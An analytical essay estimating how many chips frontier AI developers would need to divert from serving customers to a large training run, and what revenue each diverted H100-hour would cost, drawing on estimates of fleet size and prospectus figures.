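# The revenue an AI company gives up when it moves chips from customers to a training run

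## How AI companies divide their chips, and how many a training run needs

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, depend on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, for nearly everything they do. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. Companies use accelerators for serving, also called inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, and for training, which means producing a new model or improving an old one. Serving brings in money immediately, while training is an expense that may bring in more money later.

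Serving customers and training models use much the same chips, so a company can move chips from one job to the other. Diversion is a temporary move of chips from the serving fleet (all the chips answering customers' requests at a given time) to a training run (one continuous job that produces or improves a model). A company that diverts chips loses the sales those chips would have made, and perhaps some customers as well. The size of that loss matters to people outside the company who try to judge how large a model it could be training. They base their estimates on its research pool, the chips it already uses for experiments and training. A company willing to divert chips could train a larger model than they expect. Whether the loss would deter it depends first on how many chips a large run takes and how many the company can find before it has to take any that are serving customers.

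### Who owns the chips, and who can move them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing power. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of companies that own very large numbers of chips, and the parent company decides how many each division gets. Meta also needs chips to choose the posts and advertisements in its feeds, and Google rents a substantial share of its chips to outside customers.

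Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google's working chips at the end of 2025 amounted to about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. DeepMind had a little under half of that, though the estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. Google could in principle use chips beyond DeepMind's share for a training run, unless outside customers have contracts for them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that SpaceX, whose AI division SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, agreed in 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. SpaceX still owns those chips but cannot train on them while the agreement holds.

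An AI company that rents chips usually still decides what runs on them, so renting restricts it less than one might expect. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, which describes software that assigns each workload to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia or AMD chips across several clouds. Anthropic built it to save money and to depend less on any one supplier, but it would plausibly also help the company move chips from customers to training. A large training run works best on a big block of similar chips with fast connections between them, and a company that can serve customers on almost any chip can free up such a block. However, a company that rents can't count on getting more chips. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are competitors as well as suppliers, and could "prioritize their own compute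 needs".

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their own platforms, so a business can buy Claude from Amazon without dealing with Anthropic. The model's developer earns money from these sales, but Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over the chips used to serve these customers and so be unable to reassign them to research.

How much of the fleet this affects depends on the company and its accounting. Until 2026 OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and did not pay for the chips. Since a renegotiation in April 2026 it has received no share of that revenue. Epoch excludes these chips from OpenAI's fleet and thinks they might equal as much as a quarter of it. Anthropic pays for the chips behind its cloud sales, books all the revenue and then passes a share to the cloud company, so Epoch includes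 those chips in Anthropic's fleet. Epoch estimates that these sales came to about $1 billion in 2025, based on reports that the cloud companies received $360 million and that they keep around half of the gross margin. The sales made up 20% to 25% of Anthropic's serving revenue and used roughly 10% of its total computing power. So perhaps a quarter of Anthropic's apparent serving fleet may be unavailable for a training run.

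### The split between research and serving

No developer regularly publishes how it divides its chips. The few estimates that exist are based on spending. Most come from Epoch AI, and most rely on financial documents that journalists obtained.

The best-documented example is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times* that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing to train models, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research computing "amortized" over several years, meaning that the accounts spread a larger bill across those years. Epoch guessed that the period was two years, which makes the full research computing bill $2 billion. Research and development then comes to about $5 billion, or 74% of the total, against $1.8 billion for inference. A different guess would not change the share much. Four years would raise it to about 80%, and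 treating the $1 billion as the full bill would lower it to 69%.

The documents have two more serious limits. They date from September 2024, so they contain projections for the last quarter of the year. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models for its own products, which would add to spending on serving.

OpenAI's split changed quickly after that. In 2025 it spent about $8 billion on research computing, half of its total. Half of its fleet at the end of that year was around 900,000 H100-equivalents.

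Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, so research took about 60% of the total. The research figure comes from a press report of what Anthropic spent on training its models. Epoch inferred the serving figure from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving cost the other 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue. Both figures go back to company projections from December 2025, and Epoch calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". The two sum to $6.8 billion, which matches *The Information*'s report of Anthropic's whole cloud bill for the year. This gives the estimates some support, although the reports come from the same outlet and are hardly independent.

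Smaller companies spend a larger share of their computing budgets on research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, had to disclose their costs. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $38 million on serving customers in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $9 million on serving in the first half of that year. A company with few customers has little serving capacity to divert to a training run.

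These figures are all shares of spending. They match shares of chips only if an hour of chip time costs the same for research as for serving customers, and companies may well use their newer, more expensive chips for one or the other.

The totals for 2026 are much firmer because Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, but how the computing was divided is much less certain. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, its expense for computing and infrastructure reached $9.863 billion, and revenue was 1.72 times that. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares that rate with 3x per year at OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Sacra cautions that the computing cost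 in Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing cost includes more than serving customers' requests, so the ratio doesn't show the cost of serving alone.

Revenue and profit margins put some bounds on Anthropic's split. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. At the 2025 margin of 40%, serving would have cost $10.2 billion, which is more than the entire computing bill, so the margin must have risen. Epoch considers margins of up to 80%. Serving would take about 69% of the third-quarter bill at a 60% margin, about half at 70%, and about a third at 80%. Research therefore plausibly used between a third and two-thirds of Anthropic's computing in the autumn of 2026. The middle of that range matches OpenAI's even split in 2025, so an even split is a reasonable working assumption for both companies.

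Better numbers may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power, and offers a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports from that analysis that, in the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of research computing and research carried out by AI itself took about 12%. Neither figure shows how much of Anthropic's total computing goes to research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use illustrative numbers to sketch what a full disclosure might look like. In their example, research on making models more capable takes 66% of a company's computing when nothing restrains it, and 20% under an agreed slowdown, with 51% then going to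 customers.

### How much of the research pool a big run already takes

AI companies use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs, the runs that directly produce a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that were never released.

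For the two Chinese companies, the total came from their listing documents. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations used to train each released model, and simulated the uncertainty in chip prices and efficiency. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the others. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ considerably in size and business, and the pattern holds at all of them.

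So a company that wants a much larger run can start by stopping its own experiments, which customers wouldn't notice. The number of research chips a company has also doesn't determine the size of its training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than its predecessor in the same year that its research spending rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. OpenAI had enough chips for a bigger run but chose to use them for other work.

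A share of 10% is an average over a year, but a final run is shorter. If a company packs 10% of its annual research chip-hours into 90 days, the run occupies about 40% of the research pool while it lasts. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in the middle of 2024. OpenAI's whole fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 386,000 a year later, so it had about 200,000 at mid-year if it grew at a steady rate. With three-quarters of those on research, GPT-4.5 took between a quarter and two-thirds of the research pool for several months. This rough estimate suggests that developers will cut their other research sharply to train an important model, and that they have less spare research capacity than the annual figures suggest.

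### From operations to chips

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, each a single addition or multiplication. To turn operations into chips, one needs to know how fast a chip works. Manufacturers state a peak speed, and real runs reach only part of it, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Denain and Wu convert operations into chip-hours in the same way as this formula:

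H100-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

An H100-hour is the work one H100 does in one hour, or 3,600 seconds. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training.

Run A, the first of two reference runs, uses 5 × 10^26 operations. This is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which it still lists as the largest known training run. If H100s reach 40% of their peak of about 10^15 operations per second, one H100-hour yields 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations, and the run takes about 350 million H100-hours. To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), a company would need about 160,000 H100s, or about 64,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, each of which Epoch counts as 2.53 H100s.

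The result is consistent with other estimates. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, or $1.44 per H100-hour, just under the rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assume. The estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, imply between 86 million and 400 million H100-hours, so Run A would be near the top of that range.

Run B is ten times larger, with 5 × 10^27 operations. It takes about 3.5 billion H100-hours, or 1.6 million H100s for 90 days.

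Run B is close to the size that past growth would predict. Epoch finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a training run ten times as large would be on trend by December 2026. It is unclear whether any company has kept to the trend, because Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025 and there may be undisclosed runs larger than the largest known one. Run A is best treated as a minimum for what a leading developer now trains, and Run B as a size that would surprise some observers but not others.

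The 40% is the least certain number in the calculation. Denain and Wu assume only 15% to 35% of peak for the first stage of training, in part because the Chinese companies they studied use the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. The chips spend most of their time producing these attempts, which is a form of inference and uses the hardware less efficiently. Denain and Wu's main text puts this stage at 5% to 20% of peak, but their appendix puts it at 1% to 10%.

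If half of Run A's operations were reinforcement learning at 10% of peak and the other half ran at 40%, the run would take about 870 million H100-hours, two and a half times the original figure. That is equivalent to 400,000 chips for 90 days. Arithmetic at 8-bit precision doubles the H100's peak, so using it throughout the run at the same 40% would halve the original chip-hours.

A company can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Doubling the length of either run to 180 days halves the number of chips it needs. The limited size of data centers also favors longer runs. The largest data center that Epoch knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. It could finish Run A in three weeks, but Run B would occupy the whole site for nearly seven months. To finish Run B sooner, a company would have to spread it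 over several sites.

### The two runs against the fleets

The table compares both runs, assuming each lasts 90 days at 40% of peak, with Epoch's estimates of what the five largest developers used for research and serving combined at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Fleet in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Run A, share of fleet | Run B, share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% | 92% |
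| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 102% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 14% | 135% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 161% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 26% | 261% |

Epoch compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit precision, while the runs above use 16-bit speeds. This makes no difference for an H100, but for other chips the 8-bit and 16-bit ratios can differ somewhat. The error is small compared with the intervals in the table.

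In May 2026 Epoch cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centers by the end of the year, and took this to imply about fourfold growth in computing power. That would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic to about 4.8 million.

Anthropic's spending is consistent with the figure of 4.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of December. Epoch cites long-term rental prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour in August 2025, and a rise of about 30% in market prices during 2026. At $1.30 to $2.10 an hour, the $9.863 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter would pay for an average of 2.1 to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. If growth continues at four times a year, that becomes 3.6 to 5.8 million by the end of December.

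The number of chips that must come from customers is the number the run needs minus the number the company takes from its research pool. Run A needs none from customers, because a quarter of the research pool at either OpenAI or Anthropic would have covered it even at the end of 2025. The less efficient version, at 400,000 chips, would have taken a little under half of OpenAI's pool and somewhat more than half of Anthropic's. Taking that much of the pool would be painful, but GPT-4.5 is a precedent for it.

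How many chips Run B takes from customers depends on how much other research the company is willing to stop. The next table assumes that OpenAI gave half its fleet to research in both years, and that Anthropic gave 60% in 2025 and half in 2026. The table's percentages are shares of the serving fleet.

| | Research pool | Serving fleet | Needed from serving if all other research stops | If half stops | If a quarter stops |
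|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 0.87 million | 0.87 million | 0.74 million (85%) | more than the serving fleet | more than the serving fleet |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 0.72 million | 0.47 million | more than the serving fleet | more than the serving fleet | more than the serving fleet |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 | 3.5 million | 3.5 million | none | none | 0.73 million (21%) |
| Anthropic, end of 2026 | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | none | 0.41 million (17%) | 1.01 million (42%) |

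At the end of 2025, Anthropic could not have completed Run B within 90 days, and OpenAI could have done so only by shutting down its research and most of its business. By the end of 2026, both companies' fleets had grown enough that they could in principle complete it without taking any chips from customers. If a company's chip count quadruples in a year and outsiders' expectations do not, a run that would have been ruinous only requires research teams to settle among themselves who gets the chips.

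The 2026 entries depend heavily on their assumptions. If research had only a third of Anthropic's fleet, the company could stop half of that research and still have to take 0.81 million chips from serving, about a quarter of the serving fleet. If research had two-thirds of the fleet, stopping half of it would leave almost none to take from serving. Efficiency matters even more. If half of Run B were reinforcement learning at 10% of peak, the run would need 4 million chips. Even after stopping all other research, OpenAI would then have to take half a million chips from serving, and Anthropic 1.6 million, two-thirds of its serving fleet. A longer run would need far fewer chips. At the original 40% of peak and over 180 days, half of Anthropic's research pool would cover all of Run B.

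A company may therefore have to divert chips from customers if it wants a run of about this size within a few months and is unwilling to stop most of its other research. It has reason to continue that research, because the experiments teach it what to put into the run. In the table's hardest case for 2026, Anthropic stops a quarter of its research and needs about a million chips from customers. If a quarter of its serving fleet still serves customers through the cloud companies' platforms, as in 2025, Anthropic could move only 1.8 million serving chips, and the run would need more than half of them.

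## What an hour of serving capacity earns, and what it costs to replace

In the hardest case above, Anthropic would take about a million chips away from its customers for 90 days. The cost depends on what one chip earns in an hour. Based on Anthropic's figures for 2026, an H100-hour could be worth about $9 or about $2, depending on which customers lose service and whether Anthropic can find other chips to serve them.

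### Three ways to price a diverted hour

Average revenue per chip-hour is a company's sales divided by the chip-hours its serving fleet works. It is the right measure of lost revenue when moving chips to training affects all customers alike. For example, if a company gives a whole data center to its training team, has no spare chips elsewhere, and has to turn away work of every kind, it loses roughly the average for each chip-hour it moves.

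A company loses less if it can choose which work to drop. It can slow down its free service or postpone discounted jobs that can wait until morning, and keep serving the customers who pay full price. The right price for the diverted capacity is then marginal revenue, the revenue from the least valuable work on the fleet. Marginal revenue rises as the company diverts more capacity, because it runs out of low-revenue work to drop.

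The company might also rent other chips at short notice and keep serving every customer. It then loses no sales, and the diversion costs whatever it pays for the extra chips, which is the replacement cost. This cost caps the loss only if the company can rent enough chips in time and its software can run on them. If it can replace only a third of the diverted chips, the cap applies to only a third of the loss.

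A short formula combines marginal revenue and replacement cost:

cost per diverted hour = (share replaced × replacement cost) + (share not replaced × revenue from the displaced work)

If replacement costs more than the displaced work earns, the company should drop the work and rent nothing.

A company that could rent as many chips as it liked would keep renting until the last one earned no more than its rent, so marginal revenue and replacement cost would end up about equal. If a company's least valuable work earns much more than the going rent, the company probably can't get as many chips as it wants.

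### Why the lease does not reduce the loss

When a company moves leased chips from customers to a training run, it gives up the full revenue they were earning. The rent is not subtracted from that loss, because the company owes it either way. Suppose a chip costs $1.50 an hour to lease and earns $9 an hour from customers. The company is $7.50 ahead for each hour the chip serves customers and $1.50 behind for each hour it trains a model, a difference of $9.

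Counting only the lost profit is a bigger mistake for a company with thin margins. If a chip earns $2.60 an hour and leases for $1.50, the company loses $2.60 for each hour it diverts the chip, but the lost profit is only $1.10.

Anthropic's contracts fit this treatment fairly well. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven agreements in the company's prospectus, worth $630 billion in total, and reports that 70% of that value is non-cancellable. Anthropic has to pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it. It could in principle give up some of the rest. If Anthropic would otherwise use a cancellable chip to serve customers, it pays the rent either way. The rent matters only if Anthropic would otherwise return the chip. In that case, keeping the chip for a training run means Anthropic pays the rent but gives up no sales.

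The same reasoning applies to a company that owns its chips. It has already paid for them, and they wear out and lose value whether they train models or serve customers. The electricity bill doesn't change much either, since a chip draws about as much power in a training run as it does when it's busy serving customers.

Diverting chips to training avoids only the expenses that depend on sales, the largest of which is probably commission. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that the cloud companies kept about 36% of such sales in 2025. If that rate still held and applied to half of all revenue, Anthropic would save about 18 cents in commission for every dollar of sales it gave up.

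The real saving on commission is likely smaller, because Anthropic may be unable to reassign the chips behind some of its marketplace sales. The sales it gave up would then mostly be direct ones, which carry no commission. It is safest to count all the lost revenue as the loss and treat commission as a possible reduction of up to a fifth.

### What Anthropic spends on serving

Calculating average revenue per chip-hour requires an estimate of how much computing goes to customers, and press reports of Anthropic's prospectus conflict on this. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, a total of $12.1 billion. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes,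 2026) gives the total for the same six months as $8.945 billion. That total is consistent with the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent in the second quarter, which leaves $3.4 billion for the first. The $9.7 billion can't be research computing alone, because it exceeds the $8.945 billion spent on all computing.

The $9.7 billion is most likely everything Anthropic spent on research and development, including salaries and stock. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its expenses were about $17 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development leaves a plausible $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else. Research computing would then be $8.945 billion minus $2.4 billion, or about $6.5 billion, and the other $3.2 billion of the research budget would be mostly for people.

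The $2.4 billion for serving agrees with other reports. It is 15% of revenue, which implies a gross margin of 85%. The research firm SemiAnalysis also arrived at 85% for Anthropic's inference business, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese news report of a discussion among the firm's analysts. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same figure in its title. All of these figures presumably come from the prospectus, so their agreement shows only that several people read it the same way.

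On this reading, serving took 27% of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026, well below the even split that seemed reasonable from the totals alone. If Anthropic has 4.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of December and the share is unchanged, about 1.3 million serve customers and 3.5 million do research. Stopping half of the research would free enough chips for all of Run B. If Anthropic stopped only a quarter, it would need to take 0.73 million chips from customers. That is fewer than the million estimated earlier, but more than half of the 1.3 million that serve customers.

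The 27% may be much too low, because companies don't always count the computing that free users consume as a cost of revenue. Some treat it as a marketing expense. If $1 billion of Anthropic's first-half computing went to free users and was recorded under another heading, serving took 38% of the total.

### Revenue per dollar of computing

Anthropic reports its revenue per dollar spent on all computing, including computing for research, and calls the measure "compute efficiency". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter issue on the prospectus, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, which is about 40 cents of revenue per dollar of computing. That figure rose to a little under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025, about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.08 in the second, then fell to $1.72 in the third.

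A chip taken from customers should be compared with the other chips that serve customers, not with all chips as in the figures above, because chips in the research pool earn nothing directly. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.286 billion and serving compute cost $2.4 billion, which is about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of serving compute. That is more than three times the best quarterly figure for computing as a whole.

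Research chips deserve some of the credit for revenue over several years, because nobody would pay for Claude if Anthropic hadn't trained it. But over 90 days the models already exist, and the number of chips available to run them limits sales.

### Revenue per H100-hour

Converting dollars into hours requires an estimate of the size of Anthropic's fleet. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate from 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 4.8 million at the end of 2026, it averaged about 2.00 million in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.83 million in the third. The calculation below assumes that serving cost 15% of revenue in both quarters, as it did in the first half of the year, and that an H100-hour cost the same for serving as for research.

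| Step | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Cost of serving, at 15% of revenue | $1.73 billion | $2.54 billion |
| All computing | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Serving as a share of all computing | 31% | 26% |
| Average fleet, in H100-equivalents | 2.00 million | 2.83 million |
| Hours in the quarter | 2,184 | 2,208 |
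| H100-hours, whole fleet | 4.37 billion | 6.25 billion |
| H100-hours, serving | 1.36 billion | 1.61 billion |
| Cost per H100-hour | $1.27 | $1.58 |
| Revenue per H100-hour, whole fleet | $2.64 | $2.71 |
| Revenue per H100-hour of serving | $8.50 | $10.50 |

The rise between the quarters may not be real. Anthropic's computing became more expensive in the third quarter, so the cost of serving may have exceeded 15% of revenue. If it was 20%, serving would have used about a third of the fleet and earned $7.90 per H100-hour. A round figure of $9 is reasonable for both quarters.

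Fleet size is the least certain input. Epoch's 90% interval for the end of 2025 is 0.84 to 1.72 million, and carrying it forward gives a range of about $6 to $13 per H100-hour. Computing for free users could lower the figure further. If serving took 38% of computing rather than 27%, the $9 estimate would fall to about $6.40.

The $9 figure can be checked using electricity rather than chips. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to 许, that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of inference capacity rose from about $16 million the year before to more than $60 million, presumably per year. Parekh gives Anthropic's capacity in 2025 as 1.4 gigawatts, and dividing that by 1.19 million H100-equivalents gives about 1.2 kilowatts each. A megawatt then supports about 850 H100-equivalents, or 7.4 million H100-hours a year, so $60 million comes to about $8 per H100-hour. Newer chips do more work per watt, which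 would lower this to about $7. Either result is close enough to $9 to suggest that the chip-based calculation isn't badly wrong.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the estimate for it is rougher and older. Its annualized revenue was $20 billion in late 2025, according to the SemiAnalysis discussion. Its serving fleet at the end of that year was about 0.87 million H100-equivalents, which provide 7.6 billion H100-hours a year. Revenue was therefore about $2.60 per H100-hour of serving, or $1.30 per H100-hour across the whole fleet.

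OpenAI's revenue reached a pace of $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, but the roughly $8 billion it spent on serving covers all twelve months. The fleet at the end of December was between 1.6 and 1.9 times its average size for the year, depending on how evenly it grew. At the year-end pace, serving would have cost $13 billion to $15 billion a year, so each dollar spent on serving compute brought in $1.30 to $1.50 of revenue.

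Both figures slightly overstate what OpenAI earned from the chips in its fleet, because its revenue at the time still included a share of Microsoft's sales of services that ran on other chips.

The difference from Anthropic's $9 is partly due to timing. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, or about $6.4 billion per gigawatt of its whole fleet. If OpenAI's chips needed as much power as Anthropic's, OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts and earned about $10 billion per gigawatt, more than Anthropic did then. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion on roughly 3.1 gigawatts, or $22 billion per gigawatt, more than three times its figure at the end of 2025.

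The revenue from an hour of serving capacity also depends on how many users pay. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and most of OpenAI's users pay nothing. Serving them takes up chips and brings in little or no money, which lowers the average revenue per hour. OpenAI could therefore take many chips away from serving them before it lost much revenue, at least until those users started to leave.

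### What a cloud company earns from the same chip

A cloud company that rents out a chip earns far less than a developer that sells a popular model on it. Anthropic's bill works out to $1.27 per H100-hour in the second quarter of 2026, close to the bottom of Epoch's range for long-term rents. Anthropic therefore earned about seven times the rent on each hour it used for customers, and OpenAI earned about twice the rent at the end of 2025.

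A company that owns chips can free some for a training run more cheaply by taking them from outside customers who rent them than from its own AI service. If Google took chips from Gemini, it would lose whatever Gemini earned from them. If it took chips that it rents to outside companies, it would lose only the rent, plus whatever it owed under the contract. The outside company might lose six or seven times as much, but Google would not bear most of that loss.

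Some rents are much higher. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to its supercomputers. If the payment covered only Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, it would come to $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. Spread over all 620,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, it would be $2.80. The agreement covers more than one supercomputer, and SpaceX may have added chips since, so the true price could be even lower. Either way, SpaceX chose to lease chips to a competitor at that price rather than use them for Grok.

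### What the least valuable work earns

Earnings vary widely around the $9 average. Anthropic's cheapest current model, Sonnet 5.5, costs $10 per million output tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), while Fable 5.1 costs $50. Fable isn't five times as profitable per chip, because a larger model needs more chip time for each token. Discounts are a better guide to the variation. Anthropic charges less for batch jobs, which customers agree to wait for, and gives large buyers lower rates in exchange for fixed minimum spending.

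Most of the low-value work probably comes from subscriptions. They supplied 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers who pay by use supplied the rest. Parekh describes SemiAnalysis tests that measured how much usage a $200 monthly plan buys, valued at pay-by-use prices. Anthropic's plan bought about five times as much as OpenAI's. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance therefore takes up far more chip time per dollar than a business that pays by use.

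Nobody outside the company knows what share of the serving fleet subscribers use. If it is 40%, subscribers would bring in 21% of the revenue with 40% of the hours, or about $4.70 per H100-hour, while everyone else would bring in about $11.90. A company that could divert only the chips serving subscribers would then lose about half the average revenue per H100-hour.

The company might lose even less at first if it limits subscribers' usage. A subscriber pays the same fee whatever the usage limit, so tightening the limit in the middle of the month frees chips without reducing that month's revenue. The company loses revenue later if heavy subscribers cancel. A customer who pays by use stops paying as soon as the service stops. Kahn puts pay-by-use revenue at about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half total and notes that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or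 no notice.

SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's incremental gross margin at nearly 90%, or about $10 of revenue for each added dollar of serving compute, by comparing the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026. Between those periods, revenue rose by $15.1 billion and the cost of serving by about $1.4 billion. The difference reflects better models and more efficient software, which raised the revenue from each chip. The margin therefore doesn't measure marginal revenue on today's fleet, where the least valuable work could earn far less than $10 per dollar of compute.

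### What replacement chips cost in 2026

Anthropic's third quarter provides the best evidence on replacement cost, because the company rented so many chips at short notice. In its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic attributes its operating loss mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. It says the short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts.

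Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significantly more", but we can estimate one from its accounts. It spent the other $4.86 billion of its third-quarter computing costs on longer contracts. If these cost $1.27 per H100-hour, the average for the second quarter, they would have covered 3.8 billion H100-hours. The whole fleet ran for about 6.25 billion, so the $5.0 billion would have paid for the remaining 2.4 billion, at about $2.10 each. That is a little over 60% more than the rate under the longer contracts.

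This estimate is sensitive to how fast the fleet grew between the two quarters. The price would be $1.60 if the third-quarter fleet were 10% larger than assumed, or $2.80 if it were 10% smaller. The second-quarter average may also include some expensive short-term capacity, which would make the true premium larger. But $2.10 is in line with the market, since Epoch's long-term rents come to $1.70 to $2.10 after adding the 30% rise of 2026.

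Replacing an hour of serving capacity costs $2.10, less than a quarter of the $9 that an average hour brings in. A company in Anthropic's position would gladly pay the premium to keep its customers, and Anthropic did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the more expensive capacity. Anthropic evidently expected the last chips it rented to be worth at least $2.10 an hour, in sales or research.

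It is harder to know whether a company could rent enough chips. At $2.10 an hour, $5.0 billion pays for an average of 1.1 million H100-equivalents throughout the quarter. Run B would need fewer than that, 0.73 million, from Anthropic's customers if the company stopped 25% of its research, so in a sense replacement on that scale has already happened.

Yet Anthropic took months to rent those chips and needed them to keep up with its own growth, so a diversion would require a similar number on top. Forlini reports that Anthropic made deals with SpaceX between May and October 2026 worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. These may well make up most of the short-term capacity, since 许 reports that some of Anthropic's short-term deals commit it for only 90 days, and three months at $1.25 billion a month comes to $3.75 billion, or three-quarters of the $5.0 billion. If so, Anthropic found its replacement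 chips largely because one competitor had many to spare, and the next company to look for a million chips may not find such a seller.

A purchase of that size would also raise the price. Anthropic paid the $2.10 rate for capacity that sellers were willing to offer in the summer of 2026. Another million chips would have to come from other tenants, who would give them up only at a higher price. The company might then also pay higher rents when its own short-term contracts came up for renewal.

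One advantage of renting replacement chips is that they don't have to suit a training run. Anthropic could rent whatever was available, move customers there, and keep its best-connected data center for the run.

### Shortage and glut

The cost of a diversion therefore depends on market conditions in the month it happens. The table gives the cost of diverting 100,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days, or 72 million H100-hours. The $9 and $2.10 are the estimates above for Anthropic. The $5 for low-value work is based on the guess about subscribers, and the $1 for subletting an idle chip is an illustrative assumption.

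| Market and response | Cost per H100-hour | Cost of 100,000 chips for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage: no chips for rent, and customers of every kind lose service | $9.00 | $650 million |
| Shortage: no chips for rent, and the company drops low-value work | $5.00 | $360 million |
| Tight market: the company replaces half of the chips and drops low-value work for the rest | $3.55 | $260 million |
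| Tight market: the company replaces every chip | $2.10 | $150 million |
| Glut: the company would otherwise sublet idle chips | $1.00 | $70 million |

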